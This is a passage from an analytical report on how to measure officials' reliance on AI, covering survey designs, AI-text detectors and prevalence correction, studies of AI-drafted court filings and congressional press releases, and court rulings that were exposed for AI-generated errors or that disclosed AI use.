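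Answers to the second question are misleading without answers to the first. Two judges could both say that AI never changed a result they had settled on, yet answer the first question differently. One had made up her mind before opening the AI memo in all ten cases. The other never had a view of her own and signed whatever the memo recommended, so there was no earlier result for the AI to change.

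Suppose a judge had settled on a result in six cases, changed it in one of them, and had no prior view in four others. She may have relied on AI for the outcome in up to five rulings, the one she changed and those four. If she then worked through the precedents herself in three of the five, that leaves two where she may have relied on AI. The third question helps to find those two, and it also detects reliance on AI for a single point in a ruling whose outcome she decided herself.

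Clerks need their own questionnaire, covering whether AI found the cases, wrote the first draft or suggested the conclusion for their latest memo, and whether the judge knows. Agencies could ask rule writers what share of the public comments on their last rule someone on the team read in full. An intelligence service could ask analysts whether they wrote down their own probability estimate before seeing the model's.

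All of these self-reports rely on memory, which makes them less reliable. A short form that appears when an official signs a randomly chosen decision would reduce this problem. No form can capture an influence that the official never noticed, such as a precedent missing from a memo, so detecting one takes an experiment.

For the most embarrassing questions, survey researchers have a method called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then gives nobody away, but the true share can still be worked out:

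true share = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1

If 55% answer "yes", about 10% have done whatever the question describes. This method makes the estimate less precise. With 110 judges, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points, too large to be useful for something that perhaps 2% of them do. With 10,000 replies, it would be about two points, and several US agencies have given chatbots to more than 10,000 employees.

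## Estimating how much official text is written by AI

Courts and agencies publish their rulings and regulations, so researchers can look for signs of AI in the text without asking the writers whether they used it. An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a given passage. A prevalence estimate is the estimated share of a body of documents that is AI-written. Prevalence is easier to estimate accurately than whether AI wrote a particular document, because researchers can measure a method's average error rate and correct for it without knowing which documents it got wrong.

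Researchers could, in principle, use such an estimate to check the survey result that under 2% of federal judges draft filed documents with AI. But nearly all published estimates for courts so far cover documents that litigants filed.

### Fitting a mixture of human and AI text

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, treat a collection of recent writing as a mixture:

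recent text = (1 − α) × human text + α × AI text

Here α is the share that a language model wrote or substantially changed. To estimate it, the researchers collect similar texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and have a language model produce comparable ones. They count how often each word occurs in the two collections. From these counts they work out how probable each recent sentence would be if a person had written it (P) and if the model had (Q). The estimate is the value of α that makes the recent texts as a whole most probable. In other words, it maximises the sum, over all sentences, of:

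log[(1 − α) × P + α × Q]

Suppose people use a certain word in 2% of their sentences and the model uses it in 12%. If the word appears in 3.5% of recent sentences, the estimated AI share is (3.5 − 2) / (12 − 2), or 15%. The full calculation uses many words. Researchers can check the method on texts from before ChatGPT, where the estimate should be zero. Liang and colleagues got 1.5% for consumers' complaints about financial companies and 2% to 3% for corporate press releases, so their method has a small false alarm rate.

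The weak point is Q, because researchers know what AI text looks like only for the models and prompts they tried, and a law clerk may use others. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) points out that two teams used this approach on the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 and got estimates of 35% and 18%.

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate AI use without samples of AI-written text. They take 379 words that became much more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release, and project from earlier trends how often people would use them now without AI. The word "these", for example, should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every abstract written or edited with AI contained "these", AI must have been used on at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 25%, of all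 abstracts. With a large set of such words, the estimate for that month rises to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

The figure for full papers is higher partly because one AI-edited paragraph is enough for the whole paper to count as AI-assisted. Liang and colleagues instead estimate the share of the text that is AI-assisted. If a clerk used AI for one paragraph of a 40-page opinion, the whole opinion would count as AI-assisted by Holzwarth and colleagues' measure, but Liang and colleagues' figure would hardly change. Comparing the two teams' percentages therefore makes little sense.

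### Classifiers and single markers

Pangram, a commercial detector, classifies one document at a time. Its developers train a model on human and AI writing to score new texts, and the software flags a text if its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI writing but also flags more human writing. To estimate prevalence, researchers run a sample of documents through the classifier and count how many it flags.

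*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram and three other detectors on a large collection of human and AI texts. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one, and Pangram made almost no errors in either direction. It was the only detector that could keep false alarms to 0.5% of human texts and still detect AI text well. A newer version, Pangram 4, caught 97.3% of AI documents and wrongly flagged 0.3% of human ones on a set of benchmarks compiled in *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026). These numbers are impressive, but they come mostly from general writing. Pangram is also proprietary, so outsiders can test its accuracy but can't inspect how it works.

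Counting a single marker is much simpler, and anyone can repeat it. The best-known marker is the em-dash, a long dash that has no key on standard keyboards and that readers associate with language models. A count shows whether and when the mark became more common in a body of text. Using the count to estimate the share of documents written by AI requires further assumptions about how often people and models would use the mark.

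### Correcting for a detector's errors

A classifier's true positive rate is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. The flags in any sample are therefore a mix of correct ones and false alarms:

flagged share = α × true positive rate + (1 − α) × false positive rate

Solving for α gives the correction:

α = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

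This has the same form as the single-word calculation above because a flag is in effect another marker, usually a far better one than any word.

Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 2% and a true positive rate of 80% flags 3% of a court's rulings. The corrected share is (3 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 1.3%. If the false positive rate is really 3%, the corrected share is zero. Researchers can only estimate the false positive rate, and here an error of one percentage point determines whether the court appears to use AI at all. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and for a set of documents of which the detector flags 30%.

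| False positive rate | True positive rate | AI share if 3% flagged | AI share if 30% flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80% | 2.5% | 37% |
| 2% | 80% | 1.3% | 36% |
| 3% | 80% | 0% | 35% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.1% | 58% |

False positives distort an estimate most when AI text is rare, while the effect of missing AI text grows as it becomes more common. If judges' survey answers are roughly right, their rulings belong in the 3% column. Complaints from people without lawyers are closer to the 30% column, which is one reason researchers have made more progress studying them.

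With a sample of 1,000 rulings, the 1.3% estimate has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, even if both error rates are known exactly.

Researchers can measure the false positive rate by running the detector on documents of the same type from before ChatGPT. The true positive rate is harder to measure because it requires documents of the same type that are known to involve AI, and officials seldom disclose when they have used it.

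### What litigants file

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran Pangram on a random sample of 1,600 complaints filed in federal civil cases between 2019 and 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* reports that the share flagged was 1.0% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. These percentages fit a sample of about 200 complaints a year, in which case sampling error alone would put the latest figure between about 13% and 24%.

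Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls AI-detection software "a suspect research method". It objects that Pangram is a black box and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy did not include legal text. It also cites other research which found that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss AI text that has been paraphrased or mixed with human writing.

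False positives probably don't explain the 18% figure. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, which are legal text and presumably include some by non-native speakers, so its false positive rate on such documents is unlikely to exceed about 0.7%. The objection about missed text is stronger, but it implies that 18% is too low. If Pangram caught only half of the AI-written complaints, the correction formula would put the true share at about 36%.

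Georgetown Law has a stronger argument about causes. The share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. But their filings had been growing since 2021, before ChatGPT, and Georgetown Law suggests that household debt and weaker federal enforcement also drove people to court. Shah and Levy don't claim to have identified a causal effect, and no detector can show whether somebody would have sued without AI.

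A second study from 2026, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), reaches a similar figure with a different method. It examined 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers in civil rights cases and a group of other statutory cases. Cohen-Sasson combined three features of style into a score and used complaints from before ChatGPT to set the threshold for flagging a complaint. After subtracting the pre-ChatGPT rate, the share flagged was 13.9% for freely written complaints and 4.3% for those on standard court forms. Forms leave less room for AI prose, so this difference is some evidence that the score responds to drafting rather than to an unrelated change in the documents.

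Cohen-Sasson's estimate of 13.9% comes from the subtraction in the correction formula without the division, so it is better read as a minimum. If the measure's detection rate for AI-written complaints is 50 percentage points above its false positive rate, dividing by 0.5 raises the estimate to about 28%.

State trial courts handle nearly all of the country's cases. *Detection Objection*, a Stanford University study from November 2026, claims to be the first attempt to measure AI writing there, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. The study collected complaints from four state courts and found that changing a detector's settings could produce almost any estimate. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State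 Court Houses*. Legal writing uses a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, which makes AI writing harder to detect, and the developers of commercial detectors may not have trained them on legal documents.

A flagged share of 98% could mean that nearly everyone in Santa Clara drafts complaints with AI, or that the setting flags nearly every complaint regardless of who wrote it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires court documents of known origin. The Stanford researchers found some in a public database of cases where judges had caught fictitious citations, which are good evidence that the filer used AI. They combined these filings with a set of controls to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. They also developed ScoreMix, a method that calibrates detectors' scores and estimates what share of new filings look more like the filings with fictitious citations than like those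 from before ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues' approach is similar but uses words instead of detector scores.

With this calibration, the share of examined Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED reports that San Francisco's share is also above a third and that both figures exclude debt collection cases. Among people without lawyers in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026).

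Stanford HAI calls these estimates conservative, with good reason. The "AI" side of the benchmark consists of filings with invented citations, which come from careless users of AI. If someone thoroughly edits the model's draft, the complaint will look more like the older ones, and ScoreMix will tend to miss it. However, the "AI" side probably also contains some human prose, which could push the estimates up. An invented citation proves that AI supplied the citation, but the filer may have written much of the rest.

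All three studies measure what litigants send to courts, not what judges write, but their results bear indirectly on judges. Shah and Levy found that, by the second quarter of 2025, the number of docket entries from self-represented cases in their first 180 days was 158% above its average before ChatGPT. Each entry is a motion, a response, an order or some other event that takes up the court's time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with more to decide checks less of each recommendation, so litigants' use of AI could push judges to rely on AI as well.

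### Press releases from the UN and Congress

Estimates of AI use in text that officials produce have so far mostly covered press releases. Liang and colleagues applied their mixture model to 15,919 releases from United Nations country teams. The estimated AI share rose from 3.1% in early 2023 to 10.1% by the third quarter of that year, then more slowly to 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024. Some of the 3.1% is probably false positives, as in the other collections. Teams in Latin America and the Caribbean had the highest share, at about 20%.

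That was more than two years ago. Liang and colleagues suggest that measured growth may have slowed in 2024 because adoption levelled off, or because newer models wrote text that their method could no longer tell from human writing. The study of biomedical papers, which uses a different method, found steep growth through 2025, so adoption did not level off everywhere.

Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted em-dashes with no space on either side in 146,239 press releases from members of Congress between 2021 and 2025. Such dashes are unusual in American press writing because Associated Press style calls for spaces. Their frequency was 0.10 to 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024 and 0.22 in 2025. The share of releases with at least one rose from about 13% to 24.8%.

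Czuma checked several other explanations for the rise. Hyphens did not become rarer, so software was not converting them into dashes. The method of collecting the releases did not change at the end of 2024. In 224 offices that published in every year, dash density rose from 0.103 to 0.192 between 2024 and 2025, so new members were not the main cause. But a member's office can hire new staff after an election, and Czuma acknowledges that turnover may explain part of the 2025 rise.

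The study also failed one of its own quality checks. Every release opens with a place name and a dash, which Czuma's software had to remove before counting. The registered plan allowed a dash to remain near the start of at most 2% of releases, but about 5% still had one. Czuma therefore treats the result as exploratory. The failure probably matters little, because ignoring the first 120 characters of every release barely changed the result.

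These figures allow a rough minimum estimate of the kind Holzwarth and colleagues calculate. If 13% of releases would have contained such a dash without AI, then AI must have helped with at least (24.8 − 13) / (100 − 13), or about 14%, of releases in 2025. This assumes that nothing else made the dash more common, which Czuma could not establish.

The timing of the increase is a reason to be cautious about relying on a single marker. Dashes did not become more common when ChatGPT appeared, and about 97% of the increase came in 2025. Congressional staff may have adopted AI late, or they may have used it for two years with models or habits that left few dashes, in which case the count would have missed that use completely.

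Press releases are also a poor guide to whether officials use AI to make decisions. Communications staff write them after others have made the decision, so an office could draft all of its releases with AI even if its members never used it to decide a vote.

### Rulings and regulations

No full published study appears to have applied these methods to a large body of judicial opinions or to the rules in the Federal Register, although the data needed to study courts exist. *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (2026) describes a database that covers the 440,000 opinions federal appeals courts published between 1892 and 2025 and identifies the judges involved in each case. It is meant for studying how judges decide, but it could also help researchers compare each judge's recent and older opinions.

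Researchers studying judicial opinions would face some problems that hardly arise with complaints. Opinions quote briefs, which AI may have written, so researchers would have to remove quotations first. Clerks often serve for only a year or two, so a judge's style can change every autumn even without AI. And because AI text is probably still rare in opinions, the sample has to be large. If 2% of opinions were AI-written and the detector had Pangram 4's benchmark error rates, researchers would need about 3,600 recent opinions to estimate that share to within half a percentage point, plus a large set of older opinions to measure false positives.

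Such a study would pick up drafting by clerks, which the surveys miss, as well as by judges. It would not directly check the survey figure, which is a share of judges, because one judge who drafts everything with AI and twenty who each tried it once would produce very different amounts of AI-written text.

AI use would be even harder to estimate in regulations than in court opinions. Agency lawyers, economists and White House reviewers may all edit a rule's preamble, so it could mix AI and human writing. The preamble also summarises public comments, and AI may have written some of those. There are far fewer major rules than court opinions, and a small agency may publish too few for any estimate.

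Brazil could provide the best calibration data, because its courts must log the use of generative AI in writing rulings. If the National Justice Council let researchers match those logs to the published text, they could measure a detector's false positive and false negative rates on real rulings, instead of relying on filings that cite invented cases, which come from careless users. The logs would still miss rulings that judges drafted with a private chatbot, so those rulings would be wrongly labeled as human-written.

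### Why a verdict on one document is weak

A detector can be useful for estimating AI use across a whole set of rulings even if it is often wrong about the individual rulings it flags. In the earlier example, the detector flags 30 of the court's 1,000 rulings. With a false positive rate of 2%, about 20 of those 30 were written by people. The formula subtracts these 20, so the prevalence estimate is still right. But a reporter who picks one flagged ruling and accuses the judge of using AI will be wrong about two times in three.

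A flag from a better detector is more likely to be correct. If 2% of rulings were AI-written and Pangram 4 performed as well on them as on its benchmarks, about 87% of its flags would be correct. A flag would then justify asking the judge about the ruling, but it would be a poor basis for punishing her, especially since nobody has published Pangram 4's error rates on rulings. The Stanford researchers also found that Pangram either failed on hallucinated court filings or needed extensive tuning.

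Lawyers have started using such results against each other anyway. *'Defense by ChatGPT'* (Cole, November 2026) covered the US Justice Department's use of Pangram against opposing lawyers. In a Texas criminal case about illegal voting, government lawyers told the court that the other side was conducting "defense by ChatGPT", according to *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises reporting by the news site 404 Media. One defence lawyer disputed the label and said they had turned to AI under time pressure after a colleague's medical emergency.

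Some of the defence filings already disclosed that AI had helped with portions of the brief, so the detector mainly confirmed what the lawyers had admitted. The two sides disagreed about how much of the defence was the lawyers' own work, which a score for the prose doesn't measure.

People have also disputed detector results on official texts, including a magistrate judge's opinion in Oklahoma and a ruling in Colombia. Outsiders have little way to settle these disputes, because the drafts that would show who wrote what are normally confidential, and a judge who denies using AI may not know whether a clerk did. Rulings are also full of standard phrases and quotations that are not the judge's own words. Detectors' error rates measured on English essays and web pages may not hold for a legal ruling in Spanish.

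A disputed detector result is more useful as a reason to look for other evidence, such as a citation to a nonexistent case, a log entry or a clerk's account. Any of these can confirm AI use in a way that a second detector can't. Developers train detectors on similar material, so two of them may well make the same mistake.

### Evasion and imitation

People can make AI writing harder to detect by editing it, paraphrasing it or using software that rewords it. Georgetown Law cites one study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Jabarian and Imas found Pangram largely robust to rewording tools, while the other detectors' results varied from case to case. The Stanford researchers expect detection to become harder as developers train models to mimic human style.

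Successful evasion lowers the true positive rate in the correction formula. Researchers who keep using the old rate will underestimate the amount of AI text and may mistake better concealment for falling use. The size of the error probably depends on an institution's rules, because officials whose employer forbids AI have a much stronger reason to disguise it than those who may use it openly. A low estimate is therefore weaker evidence of low use in a court that bans AI than in one that allows it.

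Human writing is also changing. Holzwarth and colleagues note that people exposed to AI prose may start to copy it, which would raise the false positive rate, while others deliberately avoid words associated with AI. They don't know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller than the effect of direct AI editing. Either way, texts from before November 2022 become a worse baseline every year. A new baseline would need recent texts written under conditions that rule out AI, and very few judicial opinions are written that way.

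### Who had the ideas

In August 2026, Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". The newspaper's opinion editor defended the article as his genuine opinion. Rajendhran and colleagues use this episode to distinguish who wrote the words from who came up with the ideas. A judge accused of signing an AI-drafted ruling could offer the same defence, and a prose detector could not show whether it was true.

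Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens, a detector for ideas. A language model first reduces a document to an outline, in which each item gives a point's role in the argument and briefly describes its content. The researchers trained IdeaLens on outlines of about a million web documents, using Pangram's labels for the full texts. They reworded the outlines to remove most of the original phrasing, so IdeaLens had to learn to predict the labels mainly from the ideas.

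They then tested cases in which the ideas and the words came from different sources. In one test, GPT-5.6 models wrote documents from full outlines of human work. In another, 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 short stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the originals. The table also gives results for the original AI stories and for documents that people both planned and wrote.

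| Source of the ideas | Source of the words | Flagged by Pangram 4 | Flagged by IdeaLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | AI | 100% | 96% |
| AI | Person | 8% | 68% |
| Person | AI | 92% | 7% |
| Person | Person | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Pangram flags text based on its wording, almost regardless of who came up with the ideas. In one benchmark, it flagged 54.6% of human-written essays after a language model had made only minor corrections.

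If a judge decided to deny a motion, dictated her reasons and had a model write them up, an AI-text detector would probably flag the order, even though the decision was hers. AI prose in an order may also come from outside the court, since many American judges sign orders they have asked the winning side's lawyer to draft.

Another judge might read only an AI-written memo, adopt its recommendation and write the order in her own words. A prose detector would probably classify that order as human-written, and the memo would stay in her chambers. Many orders are also too short to test, because a judge can deny a motion in one sentence, whatever persuaded her.

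IdeaLens might detect some of these cases, but rulings would be difficult for it. It missed about a third of the stories that people wrote from AI outlines, and stories give an author far more freedom than a ruling does. Most ideas in a ruling come from statutes, precedents and the parties' briefs, so an argument that began with AI may have reached the judge through a lawyer. Rajendhran and colleagues also found that IdeaLens is more likely to classify a text as human when it names specific, checkable sources. Legal writing names such sources in nearly every paragraph, even when a language model writes it.

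Even a correct result from IdeaLens would not show whether the AI changed the outcome, because the judge might have found the same argument in the briefs and ruled the same way. To find out, researchers would need to know how she would have ruled if the memo had recommended the opposite.

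## Court rulings exposed by errors or by disclosure

A text detector can only suggest that AI helped write a ruling, but a few judges have confirmed it. Some did so because lawyers had found nonexistent quotations or people in their orders, and others volunteered it. These cases can show which tool somebody used and for what task, which the inventories and surveys rarely do. They are a skewed sample, though, because an AI-assisted ruling with no obvious mistake seldom attracts attention.

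### Two federal orders

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a class action against CorMedix, a drug company. One of the company's lawyers then wrote to the court about a "series of errors" in the opinion, including misattributed quotes. The letter did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion in July. He again refused to dismiss the case in a corrected version filed on 19 August (Konnath 2025, *NJ Judge Files Corrected Version Of Error-Filled Opinion*).

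Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Neals what had happened. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure, against the policies of his chambers and the law school. If a survey had asked Neals that June whether his staff used AI, he could have answered no in good faith.

The second order came from Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi. On 20 July 2025 he issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency measure, against a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited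 declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The order also stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate removed the order from the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version that still blocked the law. In August he refused to explain further and said the correction did not affect the substance of the ruling, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

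He did explain in October, after Grassley wrote to him too. Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Somebody then posted this early draft by mistake, before it had gone through the chambers' usual checks. The docket identifies the parties, so some of the errors were in the material the tool was supposed to summarise.

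Wingate said the mistakes came from a failure to verify information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the outcome. That is hard to accept for every mistake. Plaintiffs seeking an emergency order must show that they are likely to suffer serious harm without it, and cancelled programmes would be evidence of harm. The invented phrases concerned what the law prohibits, which was part of the dispute.

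However, both judges reached the same result after correcting their orders. This is weak evidence that AI had not determined the outcome, because each judge was reconsidering a decision he had already announced, and changing it would have amounted to admitting that the fabrications mattered. Removing a false citation could also leave in place an argument that came from the AI.

It would be more useful to know whether Wingate had told his clerk how he wanted to rule before the clerk opened Perplexity. He doesn't say in his letter, nor does he say whether he read the draft before it was posted. If he had told the clerk, then the clerk used AI to write up the judge's decision and did it badly. If he had neither told the clerk nor read the draft, then a draft that no judge had considered blocked a state law for three days.

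Both judges have since tightened their procedures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals now forbids clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders. Wingate requires a second independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all the cases it cites. Wingate's checks should catch invented cases, but the outcome can still be decided in the draft before the judge sees it.

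### A Georgia order that a lawyer apparently drafted

On the day Neals issued his opinion, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated a trial court's order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*. The wife had tried to reopen the divorce, saying her husband had not properly notified her of it. The trial court refused, relying on two cases that do not exist.

The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have prepared the order. In the husband's appeal brief, 11 of the 15 citations were also bogus. The appeals court fined Lynch $2,500 and sent the case back to the trial court. It suspected generative AI but made no finding about how the invented cases got into the order.

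So it is quite possible that nobody who worked for the trial court used AI. The judge may have decided the case personally, asked the winning side for a draft, as many American judges do, and then signed it without checking the citations. A complete log of the court's software would have contained nothing unusual. If the judge had not thought the case through, effective authority arguably passed to the lawyer, who was serving a client's interests and had given some of the work to AI.

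### The Fifth Circuit removes a judge from the case

Wingate later replaced his emergency order with a preliminary injunction, which blocked the Mississippi law until he could hold a trial. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

At the hearing in August 2026, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. This came close to asking about counterfactual influence. Rob McDuff, who represented the teachers and students challenging the law, conceded that the errors were serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order, according to *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026).

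McDuff may well be right, but a tool can affect a ruling without recommending one. A clerk who asks for a summary of the evidence and gets one that includes four made-up declarations supporting the plaintiffs will think their case is stronger than it is.

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another district judge. In his opinion, Judge Jerry Smith called Wingate's orders "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications", according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law, apparently to serve a policy agenda.

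Robinson's and Arrington's accounts report nothing in the opinion that bears more directly than this on whether AI affected the ruling. The phrase "based on falsehoods" suggests that the errors mattered, but the remark about an AI agent leaves open whether the judge or the software was responsible. Neither account reports a finding that Wingate would have ruled differently without Perplexity. The panel relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose.

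There are other reasons not to treat the decision as proof that software decided a case. The clerk used Perplexity for the restraining order in July, but the Fifth Circuit vacated the later injunction. The panel also objected to how Wingate had read Supreme Court precedents, and judges disagreed about how to read precedents long before AI. Only two of the three judges endorsed the criticism. Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case.

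The new judge's decision may not show whether AI affected the first one. If the new judge also blocks the law, perhaps AI made no difference. But the panel spent ten pages explaining how to read the statute and which law to apply, so a different result could come from those instructions.

The case is better evidence of how errors come to light. The state's lawyers noticed the wrong plaintiffs almost immediately because they knew who was suing the state. The corrected order still cited a nonexistent 1974 appeals case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Reporters at Mississippi Today searched for the case that July without success, according to News From The States, but the citation was still there when the appeals court examined the order more than a year later. The appeals court could compare the two versions only because the state had attached the original to a later motion, and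 Smith called the panel "lucky" to have it.

### A false alarm in Texas

In February 2026 another Fifth Circuit panel raised the use of AI in a case where its role was much less clear. The panel was reviewing a decision on Texas election law by Xavier Rodriguez, a federal district judge in Texas. Judge Edith Jones noted in a footnote that Rodriguez had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI on some aspects of a Texas election case. "Whether it was this case is uncertain," she wrote, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). Quoting Grassley, she warned that AI must not replace legal judgment.

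JetStream, a company that publishes advice on AI, replied that Rodriguez had run the AI only after writing his opinion, though a reader could easily conclude that he had let it help decide the case. He gave the AI the same evidence and compared its output with his own analysis. JetStream said the newspaper article had made this sequence clear.

If that is right, the AI could not have influenced the opinion. Rodriguez had adopted AI without relying on it for this ruling, the same distinction Colombia's Constitutional Court drew when it cleared the judge in Cartagena. Comparing his ruling with the model's answer could also help a judge learn when to trust the model, by showing where it disagrees with him. The order of events is the important fact, and a dated draft saved before the AI run would have been better evidence of it than a newspaper interview.

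Footnotes like this one may also discourage judges from talking about AI. Rodriguez volunteered what he had done and received a public warning. US federal courts have no general rule requiring judges to disclose their use of AI, so a judge who had done the same and kept quiet would not have had to account for it.

### What judges disclose by choice

Some judges have described their use of AI in the ruling itself. The best-known American example is Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the parties disputed whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means and whether it covers the trampoline. He reported the answers in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. The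 court decided the case on another ground, so the answers did not affect who won.

Newsom tried again a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*, where the question was whether a robber who points a gun at a cashier has "physically restrained" him. He put the same query about the phrase to three models ten times each to see how much their answers varied, and found that the wording differed but the core meaning was stable. Here too, existing precedent determined the outcome.

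Newsom gave the models a narrow task, similar to looking up a word in several dictionaries. Consistent answers are not necessarily correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake 30 times. But he published enough detail for readers to see exactly what he asked, repeat the task, and judge how much weight the answers deserve.

In the UK, Christopher McNall, a judge of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, disclosed in *Evans v HMRC* (2025) that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did not use AI for legal research. He said the case was suitable because it was a procedural application that he could decide from written submissions, with no witnesses whose honesty he had to assess.

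Summarising bears more directly on a judge's decision than defining a word does, because it affects which of the parties' points the judge notices. McNall reduced this risk by choosing a case with a short file, which a judge can read in full and compare with the summary. The same statement that the judge had checked the summary would be much less reassuring in a case with thousands of pages of exhibits, because omissions would be much harder to find.

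These disclosures probably show AI use at its most careful. Newsom and McNall could expect readers to accept what they had done, while a judge who had asked a chatbot which side should win would have much more reason to keep quiet. The disclosures show that judges can use AI for limited tasks and explain that use clearly, but not how often other judges give it larger tasks.

### Why the counts say so little about judges

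Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the largest public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. By spring 2026 it had more than 1,000 entries, of which only a handful concerned judges. Nearly all the rest involved lawyers or people representing themselves.

This ratio does not mean that judges use AI more carefully. There are far more litigants than judges, and every filing has an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes. The database also relies on courts to identify the problem in a decision. Courts readily do this when a lawyer makes the mistake, but a court that makes one itself can replace the order, as Neals and Wingate did.

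A count for England and Wales has the same limitation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). None of the cases it describes involves a judge's own use of AI. In one case, a police officer had Copilot write a victim's statement designed to obtain the highest possible sentence. In another, an insolvency judge examined a junior solicitor's chat logs and found that the tool had produced "nonsense", but litigants have no comparable way to examine a judge's chat logs.

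Any count of this kind is the product of four quantities:

exposed cases = uses × error rate × chance of detection × chance of publication

For judges, "uses" means rulings prepared with AI. The error rate is the share of those rulings issued with a recognisable AI mistake, such as an invented case. Detection means someone notices the mistake and connects it with AI, and publication means the public finds out. The errors in the CorMedix case nearly went undetected in this sense, because the lawyer who found them did not attribute them to AI.

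The error rate depends on how many drafts contain a mistake and how many of those nobody checks properly. The numbers in the table below are invented. In this example, AI use doubles from one year to the next while the models improve, and for simplicity a proper check catches every mistake.

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rulings prepared with AI | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Drafts with a mistake | 4% | 0.5% |
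| Drafts that nobody checks | 50% | 100% |
| Error rate in issued rulings | 2% | 0.5% |
| Issued rulings with a mistake | 200 | 100 |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of publication | 50% | 50% |
| Exposed cases | 20 | 10 |

Exposed cases fall by half even though AI use has doubled and nobody checks the drafts any more. Fewer rulings contain mistakes, but judges rely on AI far more than before, which a newspaper that followed only the last row would miss. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts a milder version of this pattern, because a superior checks less when the advice improves.

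The count can also rise while the number of faulty rulings falls. Suppose courts start checking every citation with software after issuing a ruling, and the chance of detection in the second year rises to 60%. The number of exposed cases is then 30, an increase of half. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, fears that people will gradually lose the ability to tell when AI is wrong. Fewer cases would then come to light even if mistakes remained just as common.

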